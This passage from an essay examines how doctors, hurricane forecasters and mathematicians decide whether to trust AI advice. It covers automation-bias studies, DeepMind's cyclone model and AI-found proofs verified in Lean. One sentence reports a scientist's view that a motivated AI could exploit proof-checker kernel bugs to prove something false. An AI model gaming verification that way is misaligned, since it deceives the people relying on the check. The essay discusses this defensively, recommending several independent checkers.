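| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Wrong suggestions misled readers at every level of experience, though they misled the most experienced least. The table compares wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the drop comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion.

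Someone who accepted all 40 suggestions would have been right on 28 of them, or 70%. The inexperienced readers did worse, because they accepted too many of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the correct ones. The very experienced readers did only about one percentage point better than accepting everything.

Very experienced readers' skill at overriding would also help much less with a better machine. If the machine were wrong 5% of the time instead of 30%, and they kept accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones at the same rates, they would be right on about 80% of mammograms, compared with 95% if they accepted every suggestion. They would probably override less often, but only once they noticed how accurate the machine was.

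In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries on 20 scans, once with AI markings and once without. On the scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called 63% normal when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the mark. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each figure comes from just 30 readings, so the results don't prove that experience protects readers completely.

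The mammogram readers and the chest radiologists may have behaved differently because the AI's advice was presented differently. The mammogram readers saw a single suggested category, which is easy to accept, especially after ten correct suggestions in a row. The chest radiologists saw probabilities, and had to work out for themselves what to do with a figure like 30%. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers in the chest X-ray experiment, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes discount valid findings.

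### Whether the pair beats the better partner

A doctor with a machine may do better than the doctor alone and still do worse than the machine alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from medicine and other fields, compared human-AI pairs with the better of the two partners working alone. On average, the pairs did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. They tended to beat the better partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. We would expect this if people can't tell which of the machine's answers to reject, because the more accurate the machine is, the more accuracy they lose by rejecting its answers.

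The average covers many tasks and many weak systems, and the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, but more recent work on radiology still finds the problem. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the program alone is more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and that combining its predictions perfectly with a typical radiologist's would raise this to 86%. Real radiologists did not combine them this well, so the best policy would send most cases either to the program alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Hospitals normally use such programs to assist radiologists, which this policy would do in only a few cases.

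Those radiologists used the program only for the length of an experiment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists, across more than 100,000 scans, as a hospital system introduced a program that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the program reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They agreed with the program much more often when it found no clot, 97% of the time.

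The fall from 30% to 12% looks like trust growing with experience, but it could also mean that radiologists were checking less carefully, since each was reading nearly twice as many scans a month. Agreement rates can't distinguish these explanations. Patient mortality did not change, so there is no sign that the greater reliance did serious harm or saved lives.

Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the program reported, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless they saw very different patients, the radiologists at these two extremes can't both have relied on the program to the right degree. Women overrode it six percentage points less often than men.

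### Why a doctor may never find out

Doctors could settle their disagreements with a machine if they later learned which was right, but overriding the machine can prevent them from finding out. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) analyses the consequences using a mathematical model in which a doctor supervises a machine that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, such as whether to perform a biopsy.

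For each patient, the doctor forms her own opinion and sees the machine's recommendation. If they disagree, she decides based on how likely she thinks the machine is to be better than she is. Because the stakes are high, she does what seems best for this patient and doesn't experiment to learn. She finds out whether the machine was right, and revises her opinion of it, only if she performs the biopsy.

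Here is a simplified example. Every year a doctor and a machine both recommend a biopsy for the same 100 patients, and 60 of them have cancer. The machine also recommends one for 20 patients who look healthy to the doctor. If the machine is excellent, 12 of these 20 have cancer. If it is mediocre, one does. The doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that it is excellent, so for each of the 20 patients she puts the chance of cancer at

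0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16

Suppose she performs a biopsy only if the chance of cancer is at least 20%. She then overrides the machine all 20 times and sees no results for these patients. She learns nothing about the machine from the other 100 biopsies, because an excellent machine and a mediocre one would do equally well on them. A year later she still thinks there is a 20% chance that the machine is excellent. If it is, she misses 12 cancers every year, even though each of her decisions is reasonable given what she knows.

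One biopsy among the 20 could change her mind. If it found cancer, the chance that the machine is excellent would rise to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04), or 75%, and she would follow the next recommendation. If it found none, the chance would fall to about 10%. But by her own rule the biopsy is not worthwhile for the patient who undergoes it, and only later patients would benefit from what she learned.

The doctor in the full model gets more feedback than this, because a biopsy done against the machine's advice also tests the machine. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that she may still hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. She may also come to believe wrongly that the machine is better than she is, because when she accepts its advice not to biopsy a patient, she doesn't find out about a cancer it missed.

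Their business school, ESMT Berlin (2023), points out that doctors can override a machine in this way without algorithm aversion. The doctor doesn't dislike machines, and she reacts to everything she sees. But she sees less than Dietvorst's participants, who learned the right answer after every forecast. Real doctors do hear about some of the cancers they missed when patients return with symptoms. But this may take months or years, and the patient may go to another hospital, where nobody knows that a machine once recommended a biopsy.

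### The doctors' case for overriding

Doctors often have information that the machine lacks. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy area on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is likely. Without a cough, blood becomes more likely, and so does cancer. A program given only the image can't tell these patients apart. In the experiment, clinical histories reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, while the AI's predictions did not reduce it significantly. When the program gave patients similar probabilities of having a condition, the radiologists gave higher probabilities to those who had it.

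This is a good reason to override a program that reads only X-rays, but a weaker reason to override newer systems, which can read the notes and ask about the cough. The OpenAI model found the lupus in the patient's records. A doctor can still examine the patient and notice things that nobody has written down. But she should check whether the machine already has the fact she is relying on.

Doctors also have a reason to override a program when a patient is unusual. A program that is very accurate on average can do badly on a kind of patient who seldom appeared in its training data. It may also not cover the patient's problem, since radiology programs learn to detect particular findings, as Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains. But almost any patient can seem unusual to a doctor who disagrees with the machine. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) offers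 a method that uses past cases, rather than the doctor's impression at the time, to look for groups of patients in which human judgment adds something to the algorithm's prediction. A hospital could then ask for a doctor's opinion on those patients and rely on the algorithm for the rest. The study applied this method to eight leading programs for reading chest X-rays. Its radiologists saw only the images, so doctors who also knew the patients might have more to add.

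Liability could make doctors more or less willing to follow a program's advice. If a radiologist dismisses a warning and the patient turns out to have cancer, a lawyer can use the warning against her, so she has a reason to act even on warnings she thinks are false. But most approved programs only support the doctor's decision, so she usually remains responsible for the diagnosis and can reasonably want to be convinced of it herself. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes this supporting role for AI as the prevailing view in the profession.

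Agarwal and colleagues checked whether fear of liability could explain their results. If that fear made radiologists reluctant to rule anything out, they would have raised their probability estimates when the AI's was higher but not lowered them when it was lower. But they did lower them when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. The cases were historical, though, and nobody could sue, so this is weak evidence about how liability affects doctors in a hospital.

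Even doctors with good reasons to override the machine need to know when their own judgment is reliable. According to research that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither a radiologist's experience nor her accuracy without AI reliably predicted whether AI would help her. Radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically benefited more.

### Giving the machine a fixed role

Hospitals can also arrange the work so that less depends on how each doctor weighs the machine's advice. Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for this in a 2025 editorial. In the announcement by RSNA (2025), the radiological society that published the editorial, Rajpurkar says the field is "stuck between distrust and dependence". One of their proposals, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, is to have AI handle some images, radiologists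 handle others, and the two work together only on the rest. The results of the chest X-ray experiment also lend some support to dividing the work.

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested a fixed but more modest role for AI in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results. For half of the women, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. For the other half, an AI program first gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and one radiologist read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for further tests.

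Screening with the AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. In interim results, it also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial doesn't separate the effect of the allocation of readers from the effect of the marks. But a radiologist who thought a high score was absurd could not cancel the other radiologist's reading, so this part of the machine's advice took effect whether or not she believed it.

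The researchers also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, many of them in women whose mammograms had seemed normal. These were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. De Véricourt and Gurkan's doctor never gets this information, because she learns nothing about the patients she leaves alone.

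## Hurricane forecasting: a public score kept every season

Hurricane forecasters find out within days whether a machine's advice was right, even if they rejected it, whereas a doctor who decides against a biopsy may never learn what it would have shown. A forecast doesn't change where the storm goes, so anyone can score every forecast once the storm has passed.

### How a forecaster works

The US National Hurricane Center in Miami issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Every six hours during a storm, a forecaster predicts the position of its centre (the track) and its strongest sustained wind (the intensity). Each forecast gives both for eight points in time, from 12 hours to five days ahead.

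Most of the advice has traditionally come from physics-based models. They start from satellite and aircraft measurements, then solve the equations that govern the atmosphere to calculate what happens next. Some, such as the American GFS and the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), cover the whole planet. Regional models such as HAFS-A focus on the area around the hurricane.

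Forecasters also average several models, because the models' errors partly cancel. If two models each typically miss by 100 nautical miles and their errors are unrelated, their average typically misses by about 71. A "corrected consensus" is an average that gives more weight to models that have done well and adjusts for their known biases.

The forecaster then writes a discussion that describes the storm, compares the models and gives reasons for the official forecast. The Center publishes it under the forecaster's name. After each season, the Center scores its own forecasts and the models' against its best reconstruction of each storm. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* (2026) page lists the errors of individual official Atlantic forecasts back to 1970.

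### A model that learns from past weather

Google DeepMind introduced its cyclone model in June 2025. The company trained it on global weather data and 45 years of cyclone records, according to the Miami television station Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). Like a physics-based model, it starts from the current weather, but it predicts what comes next from patterns in past weather instead of solving equations, and it runs much faster. It produces an ensemble of 50 forecasts, each a slightly different way the weather could develop, and forecasters look at both the average and the spread.

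Forecasters had several reasons to doubt the model. Nobody could explain its forecasts, which Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable", because they like to know why an answer is right (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). The model was also trained on historical data, which contains few extreme storms, while the laws of physics apply to storms of any strength.

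ECMWF's AI model predicted hurricane tracks better than its physics-based model in 2025, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) calls it "a total flop" on intensity. The model did no better at predicting intensity than a simple formula based on a storm's recent behaviour and on past storms.

### The 2025 scores

The first prominent test of DeepMind's model was Hurricane Erin in August 2025. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, soon shared scores showing that the model had the best track and intensity forecasts for the first three days, as Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reports.

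*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the Center's scores for the whole year. The table shows average errors three days ahead, in nautical miles (about 1.15 miles each) for track and knots (about 1.15 miles per hour each) for intensity.

| | Atlantic track | Atlantic intensity | Pacific track | Pacific intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
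| Official forecast | 81.4 | 14.6 | 52.6 | 10.5 |
| DeepMind average | 66.5 | 14.6 | 45.3 | 12.9 |
| Corrected consensus | 87.4 | 17.7 | 57.3 | 11.3 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 102.7 | 29.6 | 71.0 | 20.3 |
| GFS | 128.6 | 25.8 | 78.2 | 17.1 |
| HAFS-A | 107.1 | 16.2 | 85.4 | 13.8 |
| Simple formula | 293.5 | 31.0 | 230.9 | 19.3 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's track errors were 15–18% smaller than those of the official forecast at one to three days ahead, but slightly larger at five days. In the Pacific, its biggest advantage was at four days, when its track error was 27% smaller. But its Pacific intensity forecasts were worse than the official ones at all eight lead times. ECMWF's physics-based model was also poor at intensity, so this weakness is not unique to AI.

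The Atlantic track figures come from 103 forecasts but only 11 storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. One good season in one ocean could therefore be partly luck, but luck is less likely to explain good track scores in both oceans.

Forecasters could consult DeepMind's model before issuing their own forecasts, so the official forecast already combines human and machine. On Atlantic tracks, the combination did worse than the machine alone, as human-AI pairs often do in experiments. Forecasters seem to have given the model too little weight. Their average error was 81 nautical miles. If they had always placed the storm midway between DeepMind's position and the corrected consensus, it would have been at most 77, the average of those two forecasts' errors. If they always moved the same share of the way from the consensus to DeepMind's position,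 that share was at most 29%, about the weight Yaniv's students gave a fellow student's advice. This is only a rough guide because forecasters also used other models.

Forecasters had good reasons to be cautious about the model at first. It was new, and the Center had set accuracy records for Atlantic tracks at every forecast time the year before (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*). Forecasters also try not to change the official track sharply every six hours, because people use it to plan. Keeping the forecast steady may explain some of the lost accuracy.

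### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa formed in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025, with winds of 45 knots. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025), the forecasters expected strengthening to be "slow and steady, not rapid", and predicted winds of 70 knots after five days, when the real figure was about 120. They placed the storm's track between the average forecast from DeepMind's model and the corrected consensus. The GFS model predicted that Melissa would move northeast instead, and by that night, in Discussion Number 3, the forecaster on duty thought the GFS looked like an outlier.

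The forecasters concluded from physics-based models that Melissa could become a major hurricane. On the afternoon of 22 October the storm was badly organised, with its upper part tilted away from its lower part. The regional models predicted that it would strengthen quickly once the two lined up. In Discussion Number 6, the forecaster Philippe Papin cited these models and raised the five-day forecast to 115 knots, which was still below some of their predictions. He did not mention DeepMind's intensity forecast.

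Starting the next day, DeepMind's ensemble featured prominently in the reasoning on intensity. The table shows its role in Discussions 10, 13, 14, 17 and 18. Category 5, the highest category, begins at 137 knots. The Center forecasts in steps of five knots, so the highest forecast below Category 5 is 135 knots.

| Discussion | DeepMind's 50 forecasts | Official peak |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October, 5 pm | All at least Category 3 | 125 knots |
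| 24 October, 11 am | All at least Category 4 | 130 knots |
| 24 October, 5 pm | Most Category 5 | 135 knots |
| 25 October, 11 am | About 40 Category 5 | 135 knots |
| 25 October, 5 pm | About 40 Category 5 | 140 knots |

Melissa's winds were only 40 knots when Papin forecast that they would reach 125 knots. The forecast was startling given how the storm looked, but some of the regional models showed an even stronger hurricane. DeepMind's advice therefore mostly supported a judgment the forecasters had already reached from other models. It probably still influenced the official forecast, since they kept it near the top of the range and close to DeepMind's average.

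On the night of 24 October the newest models predicted a weaker peak, mainly because they brought Melissa near or over Jamaica sooner. In Discussion Number 15, the forecaster, Beven, expected the storm to stay offshore for at least three days and kept the forecast at 135 knots. Melissa did stay offshore. This was a good override because Beven knew which assumption had lowered the models' forecasts and had a specific reason to reject it.

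The clearest disagreement with DeepMind's ensemble came the next morning. Papin reported that about 40 of its 50 forecasts reached Category 5, but wrote that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty". He forecast Category 5 six hours later, by which time radar and satellite images showed an eye forming, the predicted tracks had moved closer together, and the latest HAFS-A forecast also reached Category 5.

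Waiting for those signs was reasonable. The 50 forecasts all come from one model and can share its mistakes, so agreement among 40 of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among 40 separate models. HAFS-A provided a more independent check. The delay also did little harm, since it concerned a difference of five knots and the Center was already telling Jamaicans to finish their preparations that day.

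Such agreement can be misleading. ECMWF reports that its AI ensemble missed Melissa's rapid strengthening entirely, although some forecasts in its physics-based ensemble predicted it. ECMWF's own reconstruction of the storm put the central pressure about 60 hectopascals too high, missing roughly half of the actual fall. An AI model trained on reconstructions like this learns from hurricanes that are much weaker than the real ones. DeepMind's model also learned from cyclone records, which may be why it did better.

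An aircraft found that Melissa had reached Category 5 early on 27 October, according to Discussion Number 24. The next day the hurricane struck Jamaica with 160-knot winds, tying the record for an Atlantic landfall. WeatherNation's *Anniversary* puts the death toll across the region at 95.

*2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, a review by Reinhart, one of the Center's senior specialists, reports that the official intensity forecasts for Melissa beat every model up to four days ahead. DeepMind's model had the best track forecasts of any model, and they were equal to or slightly better than the official ones. Reinhart also says the Center gave nearly three days' notice that Melissa would hit Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane. The forecast discussions don't quite support this. On 25 October the Center forecast that Melissa would reach Category 5 at sea but weaken to Category 4 before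 landfall, and the next morning, in Discussion Number 20, it still predicted Category 4 for Jamaica.

### The 2026 season

Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that DeepMind's model again had the best track forecasts as of September 2026, ahead of the official forecasts in both oceans. The Atlantic had not yet had a hurricane that year, so the Atlantic scores came from weaker storms.

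The first Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, came in October. Physics-based models at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the beginning that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore near Destin. Anyone who had waited for the physics-based models to agree with DeepMind's, as Papin did before forecasting Category 5 for Melissa, would have started with a track too far west.

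Meszaros reports that the official forecast, which blends several models, predicted Isaias's intensity better than DeepMind's model did. Michael Brennan, the Center's director, says the model still needs work and that his team regularly sends Google feedback.

### Why forecasters accepted it so quickly

In his discussions, Papin cited the model's record as a reason for following it. On 25 October he wrote that the AI models had the best track forecasts of the season so far, and that DeepMind's model had the best intensity forecasts. This is unusually good evidence of why an expert relied on a machine, because he wrote it before he knew how Melissa would turn out.

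The scores also explain which advice forecasters accepted. Papin used both DeepMind's and ECMWF's AI models for Melissa's track, but only DeepMind's for its intensity. This trust was close to calibrated, and it did not depend on understanding how either model worked. McNoldy still finds the lack of explanation uncomfortable.

People in another profession might have taken longer to be persuaded by a good record. Hurricane forecasters already compared a dozen models several times a day, and had learned from the corrected consensus to weight each model by its past errors. They had also seen better models help cut the errors in one- to three-day track forecasts by about 75% over a few decades. They could add a strong new model to this routine without having to admit that a machine had replaced them.

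Google's engineers also worked closely with the Center's scientists while developing the model, according to Michigan Public (2025). In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes 2025 as a season of experimentation that began with thorough verification. Forecasters may have trusted the model more because they had helped shape and test it.

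The effect of letting forecasters keep the final say is harder to judge. They could take part of DeepMind's advice, and Dietvorst's participants were much more willing to use a model they could adjust. But forecasters had the same freedom with the GFS and often discounted it, so that freedom can't explain why they favoured DeepMind's model. Nobody knows whether they would have accepted the model if they had to issue its forecasts unchanged, because the Center has never faced that choice.

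Seasonal scores are less useful for the most dangerous storms because so few occur. The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, the second-highest total on record. Even in a year like that, forecasters get only a few chances to learn how far to trust a model when it predicts a Category 5.

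## Mathematics and instrument design: strange answers that can be checked

Hurricane forecasters trusted DeepMind's model because of its record. Mathematicians don't need a record if they can check the answer itself. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with Anthropic's model Fable 5. A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another, and the conjecture, from 1939, was that such a map is reversible if a certain determinant calculated from it is a non-zero constant. The counterexample was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. Anyone can check it without trusting the model, by working out the determinant and looking for two inputs that give the same output.

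Most important proofs are much too long to check this way. Mathematicians usually rely on a few expert referees to follow the argument, but computers began to make that harder fifty years ago.

### Proofs that referees could not fully check

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to show that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest map that needs a fifth colour, so no such map exists. The calculation took more than 1,000 hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

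Some mathematicians were uneasy about relying on a program to prove the four color theorem, but people had a poor record on the same problem. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, announced in 1998, caused more trouble. The conjecture is that no way of packing equal balls fills more of the space than a greengrocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74%. The proof combined a long written argument with a very large computation. After several years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain of it but could not certify all the calculations. Hales then organised a formal proof, which spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic so that a computer can check it. He and his colleagues finished it in 2014. Georges Gonthier had already done the same for the four-colour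 theorem.

Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Hardly anyone would put that much effort into formalising an ordinary paper. AI has since greatly reduced the work required. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of formal code in 11 days. Taylor (2026) gives instructions in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results.

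### What a proof checker does

Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, a programming language for definitions, statements and proofs. A proof can cite anything in Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. While the proof is unfinished, the author can fill any gap with the word "sorry". *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) demonstrates this with the theorem that 2 = 2. Once the gaps are gone, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, and whether or not the argument looks sensible.

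The kernel itself may have bugs. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says that past bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs to prove something false, though he sees no sign that this is happening. The best protection is to run the proof through several independently written checkers, since a false proof would then have to exploit a bug in every one.

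Someone must also check that the formal statement means what the theorem is supposed to mean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean is wrong, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless because the resulting statement is false and can't be proved. It would be worse to accidentally require n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. The statement would then be true only because no such n exists, and the kernel would accept a proof of it.

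The statement is usually easy for an expert to read, but not always. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions in the statement take about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard knows of nobody who has carefully checked them all. He thinks the best evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable, because if one group were wrongly defined, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false.

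People can also assume that a Lean file proves more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper had a Lean file could easily have been misled.

OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence for Lean, because three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about 17% of the time. The way Lean's kernel works is a much better reason to believe the checked results.

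### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

Suppose a factory wants the most profitable production plan but has limited labour, materials and machine time. Each limit rules out some plans, and the rest form a polyhedron with one dimension for each product and flat sides called facets. If there is a best plan, at least one lies at a corner of the polyhedron. The simplex method, a standard way of solving such problems, looks for a best corner by moving from corner to corner along the edges.

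The number of moves it needs depends partly on the polyhedron's diameter, which is the number of edges on the shortest route between the two corners that are furthest apart. A cube has a diameter of 3. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether the diameter is always at most n − d, where n is the number of facets and d is the number of dimensions. For a cube this limit is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos announced a counterexample in May 2010, according to his page *The Hirsch conjecture*. Its diameter exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5%.

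Mathematicians then turned to a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that the diameter is never more than some fixed polynomial in n and d, such as n²d. If this is false, then in some polyhedra even the shortest route is too long for the simplex method to be fast, whatever rule it uses to choose edges.

Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some experts thought the conjecture was true and some thought it was false, while most would not have bet either way. In 2010 Gil Kalai organised an open online collaboration to settle the question, but it did not succeed (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). As late as July 2026, *Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent* (Black and Xue, 2026) studied a related question about special kinds of routes, and its title left open the possibility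 that the conjecture was true.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written disproof that constructs a family of polyhedra whose diameter grows faster than any fixed power of the number of facets. The routes between corners stay too long even if a single step can jump between any two corners of the same face, including faces with many dimensions. Sophie Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, calls this remarkably strong.

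The new polyhedra are too large for anyone to inspect, so mathematicians have only the argument to check. Huiberts asked an AI how large the smallest one in the construction is, and the AI answered that it has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, a number with ten billion billion digits. Counterexamples to Hirsch's original conjecture were small enough to examine directly. *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture* (Allamigeon, Canu and Strub, 2023) used a verified program to compute the corners and edges of one and measure its diameter.

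### Believing before reading

Huiberts accepted the disproof without looking at it, because it came with a Lean certificate. Kalai had heard the news in an email from another mathematician, Jesús De Loera. By 28 November, Kalai was announcing that the conjecture was false, and De Loera was planning an online seminar to study the results. Two days later, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reported that no human had yet verified the preprint.

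Mathematicians usually study a proof before believing it. Here it was reasonable to believe the proof first, provided that someone had read the formal statement, which a Lean file does not guarantee. Checking the statement takes little work in this case, since corners, edges and facets are much easier to define than the finite simple groups.

The disproof also barely conflicted with the experts' intuition, because they had no settled opinion. Nor did it contradict what they knew from practice. Huiberts explains that real programs for the simplex method use many tricks that the conjecture leaves out, such as slightly shifting the limits. She and her colleagues had already shown that a version with shifted limits is fast in every case.

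A more surprising result came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had assumed was true. The hypothesis is roughly that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says he lowered his confidence in another famous conjecture, P ≠ NP, from 97% to 95% in response. Ideally, experts would treat superhuman advice as he did, accepting the surprising result and adjusting related beliefs.

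Sometimes people are surprised by the machine's method. Mathematicians have long asked how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four are not enough. Gasarch (2026) recounts in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that when he heard OpenAI had ruled out five colours as well, he assumed its AI had searched cleverly for a larger network. It had instead shown that any colouring with five colours would imply a better-behaved one, and that the better-behaved one can't exist. His wrong guess about the method gave him no reason to doubt the theorem.

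### VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later that day. The theorem compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant grows only as a power of the table's size. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that this is not true of the permanent, and both proofs show that he was right. Both came with Lean code, which Aaronson says certifies them well beyond what a journal would normally require.

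Three days earlier, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to n differs from a simple estimate by not much more than the square root of n. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Alpöge said that a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

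*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how mathematicians certified a proof within a day, even though nobody could read the argument and its author's employer stood to gain from the announcement. Without a checker, they would have had good reason to wait. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib before the proof appeared. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

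Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, separately written kernel found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results the theorems rely on.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in the draft with the help of AI models. Although mathematicians could read Masullo's proof, the only one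 they could yet rely on was Alpöge's, which they could not read.

### Certain but hard to understand

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years. Jäger feared that people would lose this understanding when they replace their own reasons with an authority's judgment. A mathematician who knows only that a theorem is true can cite it but can't adapt its proof to her next problem.

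Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast program can approximate the best solution to certain problems. OpenAI's October release included a proof with Lean code. In messages that her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that it was impossible to read without AI help. The citations were often irrelevant, and the proof relied on a new code she called "some alien craziness". She asked an AI model to assemble one of its main claims from pieces scattered across the paper. She still thinks there may be another proof that uses a more natural code.

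The paper that comes with a Lean proof may not contain the argument that Lean's kernel checked. According to Torres's summary, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen studied OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one. The Lean check still supports the theorem, but the written argument that readers learn may contain a mistake.

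Mathematicians have started to produce readable versions. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide to the Riemann proof, written with three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, but proves none of them outright. Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues have gone further with a smaller problem. They published a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, and said that AI had generated all the main ideas. They verified the argument themselves, then simplified it.

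Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, argues that the profession should give less credit for proving something first and more for this work of digestion. He thinks the most valuable part is finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". His proposal is about what people should do once they accept that the machine's theorems are true. The grandmasters similarly had to work out the ideas behind moves they already believed were good.

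### Detectors that no physicist would have drawn

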